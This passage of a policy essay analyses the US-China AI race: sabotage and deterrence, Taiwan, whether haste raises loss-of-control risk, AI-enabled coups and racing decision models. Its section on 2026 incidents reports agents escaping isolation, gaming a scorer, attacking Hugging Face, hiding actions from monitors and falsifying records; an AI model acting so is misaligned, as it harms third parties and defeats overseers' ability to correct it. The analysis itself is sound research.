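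Clear limits have drawbacks too. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Mueller notes that a rival that knows where a red line is can safely go up to it. Political leaders also like to keep their options open, and in the past decade American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out threats to enforce red lines. But a vague threat lets the country leading the race hope that it can finish before anyone acts.

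Mueller asks how a country could deter attacks on its AI projects. It could protect them, threaten to retaliate or reassure its rivals. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can target whichever weak point remains. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a country that is already losing, because it might accept damage to its own weaker AI industry in exchange for damage to the leader's. Retaliation also requires the victim to know who attacked. Reassurance might include sharing technology or even deliberately leaving data centres exposed.

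Protection therefore undermines MAIM. If America made its data centres safe from attack, China could no longer stop an American bid for dominance, but if America left them exposed, China might attack a project that wasn't such a bid. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour protection in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want America to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

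### What would make an attack more likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt countries into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. They set out factors that make preventive attack more or less likely and apply them to AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sums up their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. He draws the uncomfortable conclusion that governments need to understand what powerful AI could do, but that explaining it to them might make war more likely.

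An example shows how much belief matters. Suppose a government considers nuclear war and domination by its rival equally bad. Covert sabotage would reduce the chance of domination by a fifth but carry a 1% risk of nuclear war. Missile strikes on data centres would reduce it by three-fifths but carry a 25% risk. The table shows the total chance of either disaster.

| What the government does | If it expects a 10% chance of domination | If it expects a 40% chance | If it expects an 80% chance |
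|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Sabotages covertly | 9% | 33% | 64% |
| Launches missile strikes | 28% | 37% | 49% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern seems plausible. Sabotage is worth trying even for a government that thinks domination is unlikely, because the risk is so small. Missile strikes become the best choice only when the government thinks domination is about as likely as not. If it considers nuclear war much worse than domination, it would need to be more certain of domination before striking.

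Leaders might expect a rival to dominate them if they could see that its AI was rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues think a government might then risk nuclear war, as America did in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Mueller points to Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. He adds that the country in front might also attack after building AGI, to stop anyone else from catching up.

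Several things could keep China from attacking even if it were losing the AI race. Mueller suggests that it might be content to let America reach AGI first, because it expects to copy the technology and put it to better use. Bombing American laboratories would then destroy the research it hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively control an AGI built by a private company. And a large missile attack could be traced to China, so it would expect American retaliation, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Small acts of sabotage are harder to trace and therefore to deter, but they achieve less.

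A large-scale preventive attack seems unlikely while leaders doubt that superintelligence is near. Sabotage seems much more likely, and it might escalate gradually as each side retaliates.

### Taiwan

If the United States led the race, China could hurt the American AI programme without attacking American territory by attacking Taiwan. American companies depend on Taiwanese chips, while export controls deny China many of the best ones, so losing Taiwan's factories could damage America's programme more than China's. China also claims the island for reasons unrelated to AI, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether an attack was partly meant to slow American AI.

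An attack on Taiwan would probably come too late to stop a project that was nearly finished. Losing Taiwan would cut off the supply of new chips, but data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. An attack would do more to slow America over several years, so China would have more reason to consider it early in a long race than in the last months of a short one. It would also risk war with America and badly damage China's own economy.

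Fearon thinks better AI-driven targeting could also help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion of Taiwan. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and he thinks America could reduce the danger by moving and hiding its weapons. Mueller notes that even in a war over Taiwan that had nothing to do with AI, either country might attack the other's AI industry. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making advanced chips in America, which would leave its AI programme less exposed to a crisis in Taiwan. The new factories would take years to build, and until then America would still depend on Taiwan for chips.

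### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives. In that period, governments know that powerful AI may be coming but can't tell how close their rivals are or what they intend. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between America and the Soviet Union. She argues that faster development could shorten the dangerous period if governments could follow each other's progress.

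Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent wars. Governments could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and where a crisis might lead. If several countries' systems gave similar forecasts, their leaders might be less likely to misunderstand one another. She accepts that the systems could make mistakes and that governments might trust them too much.

Shortening the period of uncertainty is safer only if it doesn't make each year much more dangerous. With a 1% chance of war each year, the total risk is about 18% over 20 years but only 5% over five. If haste raised the yearly risk to 4%, five years would be about as dangerous as the original 20. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed is dangerous because companies and countries cut corners on safety and security to stay ahead. He also warns that a country might feel compelled to strike first if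 it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments can observe test results, computing power and other signs of progress. But countries in a race have good reasons to hide them, as she recognises, and she suggests that China in particular might prefer secrecy. Openness also prevents only wars that start from a mistake. If AI were about to give America a decisive advantage, China would learn from better information that it had to act soon.

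### Beliefs that lead to dominance, deterrence or war

In the short run, governments' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. The table shows how the laggard's beliefs could affect what happens.

| | The laggard thinks it can stop the leader at a bearable risk | The laggard thinks it can't stop the leader |
|---|---|---|
| It expects the leader to gain a decisive advantage | Deterrence if the leader takes the threat seriously, and sabotage or war if it doesn't | Dominance if the laggard is right, though it might make concessions or attack in desperation first |
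| It doesn't expect this | Continued rivalry if it is right, and dominance if it is wrong | Continued rivalry if it is right, and dominance if it is wrong |

One country is most likely to dominate if AI can defeat nuclear forces, the rival either doesn't realise this or can't act in time, and the leader is willing to use its advantage. These conditions could all hold, but only if the leader keeps a transformative project secret or finishes it very quickly. They are less likely to hold if the leader boasts about winning.

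War could also start if the laggard wrongly believed it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent, or if the leader wrongly believed it could disarm its rival. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

Deterrence through sabotage requires the most agreement between the two governments. Both have to believe that AI could be decisive, that sabotage would work, and that the other side can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary research. Nuclear deterrence requires only that each side believe some of the other's weapons would survive an attack. If both governments agreed with Fearon that some weapons would survive, neither would have much reason to bomb the other's data centres. A country that made its nuclear forces harder to destroy would therefore have less to fear from coming second, and less reason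 to attack the leader.

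## Whether racing makes loss of control more likely

Well-protected nuclear weapons might save a country from a rival's AI, but not from its own. Very capable AI might escape control however slowly people developed it, so the danger of losing control isn't by itself an argument against racing. People who want a country to slow down also have to show that haste adds to the danger.

### When speed makes a difference

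How much a race raises the risk of losing control of AI depends on how hard AI is to control. Suppose a race leaves researchers one year to find reliable control methods before superintelligence arrives, and a slower pace leaves them three. Suppose also that people keep control if the researchers finish in time and lose it if they don't. The table shows three invented opinions about how long the work will take.

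| | Done within 1 year | Done in 1 to 3 years | Takes longer | Risk in a race | Risk at the slower pace | Added by racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 95% | 4% | 1% | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| Undecided | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Pessimist | 2% | 8% | 90% | 98% | 90% | 8 points |

The optimist thinks the methods will probably be ready at either pace, and the pessimist thinks they probably won't be ready at either. The undecided person thinks racing adds much more risk than either of them does, because the extra two years could well determine whether the methods are ready.

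Narayanan and Kapoor are close to the optimist. Lifland (2026) is closer to the pessimist in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He doesn't think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Even a pessimist could think racing adds a great deal of risk compared with a slowdown that long, so people who argue about the added risk need to say what they are comparing a race with.

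Amodei thinks the risk of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and so is not fixed. He believes the right choices could make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. But if Amodei is even partly right, the case against racing gets stronger, because haste would affect these choices.

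### How haste could add risk

Miles Brundage's essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives the most detailed account of how competition leads to carelessness. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if other developers relaxed theirs.

Brundage's main example is testing. Companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks. Better procedures could explain some of the change, but he argues that if they explained all of it, companies would fix more of the obvious problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding systems such as Anthropic's Claude Code still cheated on some problems.

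That reply isn't quite enough, because newer models can do more, so more can go wrong. Companies might miss extra problems even if they tested as thoroughly as before. Flattery also falls far short of loss of control. The shorter tests are still worrying, because some kinds of misbehaviour appear only in long or unusual tasks.

Haste also leaves less time for research. Brundage thinks it is getting easier to build AI that knows what people want, but that it is still hard to build AI that cares about it. A system with some other goal might try to escape its computer network so that nobody could interfere. He hopes solutions exist but thinks they may require great care and significant trade-offs. A developer in a race would be reluctant to use a method that made its AI safer but slower or less capable.

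Competition could also lead people to hand work to AI before they can trust it. Brundage expects armed forces to automate because they will come to see being more cautious than other countries as too great a disadvantage. The same pressure applies to AI research, where a company that checked every step would fall behind one that let its agents work unsupervised.

Secrecy can hide warnings that would make other developers more careful. A company may keep quiet about a dangerous failure because admitting it could help competitors and attract regulators. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee good security. Brundage cites a RAND study that found leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated government hackers. If a careless group stole a model from a careful one, the careful developer's precautions would no longer protect anyone.

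Nearly all of this evidence comes from competition between companies, and much of that competition would continue even if China left the race. A race between countries could make the problem worse if governments removed safety rules to help their companies win. It could also reduce the problem if a government merged its country's companies into one project, which would no longer have to hurry to beat a domestic competitor.

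### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

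Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

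KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. The article also lists incidents at other developers.

| Developer | What its AI did | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking skills | Google disclosed it in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked |
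| Anthropic | Hacked three organisations | Anthropic announced it in July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | Hacked another company after a configuration mistake gave it internet access | Meta confirmed it in August |

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

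These incidents show that developers can't yet rely on their AI to stay within the limits they set. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments, and that researchers don't think better security alone will solve the problem. The attempts to falsify records are perhaps the most worrying, because people can't correct behaviour they don't know about.

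But none of the incidents involved a superintelligence, and none put an AI permanently beyond its developer's reach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, not to take power. Many of them stopped early on 12 July, but Wijk and colleagues don't know why, so the way the attack ended offers little reassurance.

The investigation also gives some support to the worries about secrecy and delegation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although they say they noted any important removals. They also admit that some of their judgement calls took into account the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders in. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers OpenAI's own report, published the same day, and what the company still hadn't disclosed. The investigators had so many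 long transcripts to read that they used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis of what other AI had done.

### Whether haste caused them

Haste might explain why several companies made configuration mistakes within a few months. A developer with more time might have checked its test environments more carefully, or started with a hundred agents instead of tens of thousands. But the technology is also new, so even unhurried researchers could have included impossible tasks by accident or failed to predict that isolated agents would find one another. Developers also use similar training methods, so their models might misbehave in similar ways however quickly they were developed.

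To isolate the effect of racing, we would need to compare racing developers with one that has equally capable AI but no competitors, and no such developer exists.

METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the investigators would ask whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months. To learn whether racing contributed, investigators would also have to ask who set the schedule, which precautions employees had proposed, and whether managers rejected any to save time.

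### Pauses under competition

Competition doesn't always make developers reckless, since some paused training voluntarily in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI later said that only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's full hacking abilities. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

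OpenAI paused again after the September incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training on 1 October. In late September, OpenAI also halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

Anthropic said at the end of August that it had stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough by then. The delay was still in effect in early December. Anthropic has also paused the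 general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. This directly addresses the danger of delegating AI research too early, although two weeks isn't long to find a subtle fault.

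Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued inside Anthropic and that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical. Nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would have started, and the company released new versions of its products in early November. The author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because its filing for a stock market listing mentioned a delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The filing also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic down relative to its competitors. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day Amodei described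 the delay, but this is little evidence of how investors judged it, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

Anthropic had weakened its formal commitment earlier in the year. Its previous policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the February 2026 version dropped this pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

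The weaker policy and the later delay are compatible. A company that is comfortably ahead can lose six weeks and keep its lead, but one that is level with its rival might not feel able to wait. This roughly matches Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which teams with a large lead stay careful and close races are dangerous. American companies lead Chinese ones by so little that they could take only a few such delays before losing their lead. The pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't rule out restraint, but much weaker evidence about what companies would do in a close race with China, especially if their government wanted them to hurry.

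Competition can also encourage safety. Amodei says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. But he accepts that this approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

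### Whether AI can speed up safety research

A race might be less dangerous if AI sped up safety research as much as it sped up everything else. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI's help. If safety research also went twice as fast, researchers could do the same amount in half the time.

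There has been some progress. During its September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its own systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including some that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. But on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers haven't verified this.

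Security is probably one of the easier kinds of safety work to automate, because it is fairly easy to tell whether an agent has escaped. Telling whether a superintelligence has the right goals is much harder, and an AI that helped with that research might have the wrong goals itself. Faster security work might therefore do little about the part of the problem that worries Lifland most.

### What expert surveys measure

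Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*, the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite for its forecasts. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When asked for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, researchers gave a median answer of 10%.

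Those answers can't both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each question, and the change in wording evidently doubled the answer. A survey this sensitive to wording is weak evidence on whether racing adds a few percentage points of risk.

Even perfectly consistent answers wouldn't measure how much risk racing adds, because the questions concern the future each respondent expects, including any racing. Suppose two researchers both answer 10%. One thinks the risk is 10% with or without a race. The other thinks a race is 60% likely, and puts the risk at 16% if there is one and 1% if there isn't. The same answer can therefore come from someone who thinks racing adds no risk and someone who thinks it adds 15 percentage points.

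Respondents to the survey disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. That question is closer to the one about racing, but people might prefer faster progress for its medical or economic benefits even if they thought it made loss of control more likely.

In a better survey, each expert would estimate the chance of losing control if America and China race, and the chance if both take, say, five years longer. The questions would have to specify whether companies still compete in the slower case and whether a third country might overtake both. The answers would still be opinions, but they would show how much each expert thinks racing changes the risk.

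Developers could provide stronger evidence if they all reported unauthorised actions in the same way, along with the number of test runs. Researchers could then see whether incidents became more common when companies shortened their tests. Anthropic's figure of three organisations in 141,000 runs is a start, but it means little without figures from other companies for similar tests. Researchers could also compare OpenAI's incidents before and after its pauses. A fall wouldn't prove that the pauses had helped, because OpenAI also blocked internet access. Researchers would need to know which precautions the company could have taken without pausing.

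Records of delayed or cancelled safety work would be the most useful evidence, because they would link deadlines to particular failures. A regulator could require companies to keep them, and embedded evaluators could check them. But the records would describe today's AI, which developers can still shut down, and a superintelligence might fail in ways that no developer had seen.

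## How good the winner's world would be

If a country won the race, kept control of its AI and avoided a war, whether the risks had been worth taking would depend on what it did with its power. Advocates of racing rarely discuss this separately. Mateusz distinguishes the claim that AI can give America a decisive advantage from the "beneficial US hegemony thesis", which is that it would be good if America had one. Mateusz thinks advocates either assume that American values are better than other countries' or don't care what would be good for those countries.

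### The hopeful account

A dominant democracy could probably prevent great-power war, because no rival could hope to win one. Scholars of international relations call the present system anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. Rendall and colleagues accept that a country with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy. That country could stop anyone else from building dangerous AI or new biological weapons without getting every government to sign a treaty. If AI made it many times richer, it could also end poverty abroad with a small part of its income. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would similarly share AI's benefits with countries that joined.

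Some of these benefits don't require a winner. Rendall and colleagues suggest that growth driven by AI might ease tensions between countries, encourage liberalisation and largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. AI might also help governments monitor arms control agreements and make binding commitments. Two cooperating countries could have much of this too. The case for winning therefore depends on what only a dominant country could provide, mainly the power to enforce peace and keep others from getting dangerous AI.

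America was by far the richest country after 1945. It helped rebuild Western Europe and Japan, but it also helped overthrow governments in Iran and Guatemala. The Soviet threat gave it a reason to treat its allies well, and a country that won the AI race and had no rivals left would lack that reason.

### Who would command the AI

*The Manhattan Trap* warns that a country could win the race and lose its democracy. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how this might happen. It points out that even dictators today need soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay, leak or resign. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check.

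Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage such a coup, and warns that it could happen even in an established democracy. Very capable AI would help them in several ways:

- Leaders could build an AI workforce that was loyal only to them. A president whose drones took orders from nobody else would have no soldiers to persuade.
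- AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Someone at an AI company might train a model to serve them, and the army might then adopt it without knowing.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is better than any human expert at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They could prepare a coup before anyone outside knew that such AI existed.

A race would probably make all of this easier. A government in a hurry has reasons to keep its best models secret and to give its armed forces AI before anyone has tested it properly. It might also merge its country's AI companies into one project, which would put the best AI under a single chain of command. To guard against a coup, a country could require military AI to refuse unlawful orders, let auditors look for hidden loyalties, and give courts and legislators AI as good as the president's. But it would need these safeguards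 in place before AI was good enough for a coup, and a race would leave less time to set them up.

Solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger and could make it worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, presents this as a dilemma. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while an aligned one would give the people who controlled it more power than anyone has ever had. They could take over covertly, or manipulate people into accepting them as leaders. The paper concludes that plausibly no human can be trusted with so much power. The dilemma is less severe if the AI obeys the law instead of its owners, but somebody would have to build it that way, and the owners might prefer an AI that obeys them.

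A coup could also end with a misaligned AI taking power for itself. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check at the same time.

### Whether a bad regime would end

Dictatorships have so far been temporary. Dictators die, their successors change course, their supporters desert them and foreign enemies defeat them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AI could remove most of these causes of change. A computer can store a detailed statement of a regime's goals and correct any copying errors, so the goals need not drift. AI systems pursuing those goals wouldn't grow old, and they could replace officials and police who might rebel. If the regime had no serious foreign rival, it might last for millions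 of years. Even if this is possible, a winner might not choose to do it.

The same methods could protect a good constitution, but they would preserve its mistakes too. If a country had made its laws permanent in 1750, it would probably have made slavery permanent. People today may be making equally serious mistakes without realising it.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI*, a LessWrong post, argues more optimistically that even one person in command of an obedient superintelligence would probably do good, because most cruelty by rulers has come from greed, fear or ignorance. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber. A Soviet official who promised to triple his region's meat production slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A ruler with a superintelligence would have honest advice, no rivals to fear and so much wealth that generosity would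 cost almost nothing. The post also argues that such a ruler would be unlikely to permanently rule out a change of mind, since that would mean giving up freedom.

The post puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%, but admits that its predictions are unreliable. One of its main historical examples, the treatment of Russian serfs, relies entirely on answers from two AI models. The post also accepts that some errors might persist. For example, a ruler might never recognise that AI systems can suffer, or might prevent ethical and cultural progress. Competition for power also tends to favour bad people and make them worse, so the winner may not be a typical person.

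Its optimism depends heavily on rulers becoming better people over time. *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey*, a companion post, objects that most people wouldn't think to ask an AI to help them grow. A ruler with a constant 0.1% chance of asking each day has a 97% chance of asking within ten years. But if the daily chance halves every year as the ruler settles into a comfortable life, the chance of ever asking is only 41%.

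### Domination by people or takeover by AI

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, although most people would rather live under a human dictator than under an AI that nobody controls. Davidson calls the piece a rough research note and has limited confidence in its conclusions.

Davidson expects the average AI to meet human moral standards better than the average person does, because people and AI get their values in different ways. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from behaving badly when nobody is watching. Developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour, and they can monitor it much more closely than a society can monitor its members.

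But an AI that seized power would not be an average one. If nine AI systems in ten had excellent values and only the tenth would ever take over, we could learn little about life under its rule from the other nine. Davidson accepts that a takeover would be evidence of bad values, and that AI values might vary more than human ones. Still, an AI might reject human control yet have fairly decent goals, because developers could fail to make it obedient but partly succeed in making it kind.

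Davidson expects people who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed and callous, and thinks they are more likely than an AI to act out of revenge or sadism. An AI would also make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a dictator who took an AI's advice could avoid them too.

Davidson worries most that developers will increasingly train AI on automated tasks, such as coding, that reward getting things done. An AI whose drives came from such training might fill the future with things of almost no value to people. The attack on Hugging Face makes this worry more serious, because the agents carried it out even though they had learned to behave well elsewhere.

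In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter replies that AI systems often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended, and that those goals may make no sense to people. The commenter also thinks an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to cause extinction. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, and even a tyrant who wants people to cower needs some of them alive, whereas an AI might wipe everyone out as a side effect of something else. A tyrant's regime might also eventually improve, but humanity could not recover from extinction.

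Another commenter objects that every human so far has depended on other people. A ruler who could replace everyone with AI companions and servants might kill most of humanity, or not care whether it survived. Someone else argues that the useful comparison is between a world where developers barely solve alignment and one where they barely fail, in which the AI might keep some human values.

The argument that extinction is worse than dictatorship seems the strongest, but it is somewhat weaker if a tyrant could make the regime permanent. Someone who expects every dictatorship to end should much prefer one to extinction, but might not if they expected a cruel ruler's regime to last for millions of years. Without a race, countries could spend extra years making AI obedient. This would reduce the chance of an AI takeover, but it would protect people from a dictator only if governments also used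 the time to limit who could command the AI.

### Countries outside the race

About four in five people live outside the United States and China. They would share in any catastrophe, but their governments have no realistic chance of winning the race.

Today other countries have things the superpowers want, such as minerals, markets, military bases and skilled workers. They can also threaten to move closer to the other superpower. A decisive win would leave only one superpower, and with enough AI and robots it would need much less from anyone else. It might still share its wealth, but it could stop whenever it liked. A poor country might accept depending on the winner in return for a much higher standard of living. A country that is already rich would gain less and give up more independence.

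Countries also disagree about who should win. Japan and most of Europe would presumably prefer an American victory, some governments would prefer a Chinese one, and many would probably prefer that neither side win.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a way to give more countries a say. AI chips would contain a secure processor that enforced agreed rules, and the rules would expire unless the approving countries renewed them. Each approver could therefore veto advanced AI research. Aarne and Petrie think this might be justified because the research could affect everyone's survival. But there might be only three approvers, all of them major states or blocs, so most countries would still rely on others to use the veto.

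### How much risk a win is worth

Aarne and Petrie also offer a simple way to combine these judgements. Two countries have agreed to limit their AI development, and each is deciding whether to break the agreement and race. Cooperation is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. If a country breaks the agreement first, racing pays when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) > 1

where U(W) is the value of winning safely, P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the country's chance of winning if it breaks the agreement first. With a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 70% chance of winning, the last two terms multiply to 0.56, so winning has to be worth more than about 1.8 times as much as cooperation.

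Aarne and Petrie think a U(W) of at most 1.5 is reasonable. It would be near 1 for a government that is mostly content with what it has, and between 2 and 10 for one that values territory and resources in proportion to their size. If U(W) is 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a country should race only if its chance of winning is above 74%. They assume that cooperation is safe. If cooperation also carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, the U(W) needed to justify racing in the earlier example would fall from 1.8 to 1.6.

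Losing is also worth 0 in this model, which makes it as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie call this unrealistic, since governments would probably rather lose to people than be destroyed by AI. If U(L) is the value of losing safely, the condition becomes

(1 − P(doom)) × [P(W|D) × U(W) + (1 − P(W|D)) × U(L)] > 1

The table shows how much winning has to be worth, again with a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 70% chance of winning. In the last column, the country thinks that if it keeps the agreement, there is a 50% chance its rival will break it. The rival would then have the 70% chance of winning.

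| Value of losing | Winning must be worth more than this if the rival would keep the agreement | Winning must be worth more than this if the rival might break it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| 0 | 1.79 | 1.14 |
| −1 | 2.21 | 1.05 |
| −2 | 2.64 | 0.95 |

The prospect of a worse defeat gives a country that trusts its rival a reason not to start a race it might lose, but gives a distrustful country a reason to go first. With these numbers, the effect reverses once the chance that the rival will break the agreement passes 43%. Two governments that fear foreign domination equally could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to race. In the bottom row, the distrustful country would race even if winning were slightly worse than cooperation.

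The same formula gives the highest chance of catastrophe that a country should accept. The next table assumes a 70% chance of winning and a rival that would keep the agreement.

| Value of winning | If losing is worth 0.5 | If losing is worth 0 | If losing is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17% | 5% | Racing never pays |
| 2 | 35% | 29% | 9% |
| 3 | 56% | 52% | 44% |
| 10 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

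The value of losing matters a lot when winning is only moderately better than cooperation, but hardly at all when winning is ten times better. A government that believed the most hopeful account of victory could accept a very high chance of catastrophe. But someone who thinks survival matters far more than who is in charge might value winning at 1.01 and losing at 0.99, and should then accept at most a 0.4% chance of catastrophe.

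The danger of a coup also lowers the expected value of a win for citizens. Suppose they value a win at 2 if their democracy survives and at 0 if a small group seizes power. If losing is worth 0 and the chance of catastrophe is 20%, an 11% chance of a coup is enough to make racing a bad bet for them.

A country outside the race can't win it, so it should consider how good the world would be under whichever country did. Suppose it values cooperation at 1 and catastrophe at 0. If the race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, the country should want the race only if it values the winner's world at 1.25 or more on average. If it values an American victory at 1.5 and a Chinese victory at 0.5, America would need at least a 75% chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided.

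## Whether the United States and China are racing for dominance, and whether they can agree to slow down

If the race is a coordination game, what the American and Chinese governments do depends partly on what each thinks the other wants, and either could be wrong.

### American policy

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the clearest official call for a race to AGI. Its 2024 report, which Rendall and colleagues quote, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" the technology. But the commission only advises Congress. The Trump administration set out its own policy in a July 2025 AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the plan is mostly about power supplies, data centres, chip factories and removing regulation. It also encourages American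 companies to release open models, so that other countries don't depend on Chinese ones. In the foreword, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

The plan doesn't mention AGI or the risk of losing control of superhuman AI, though it calls frontier systems "poorly understood" and recommends that agencies support research on controlling them. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House, told TIME that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely. So in 2025 the American government was removing rules to stay ahead of China, but it mostly didn't expect the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner thinks makes the race worth winning.

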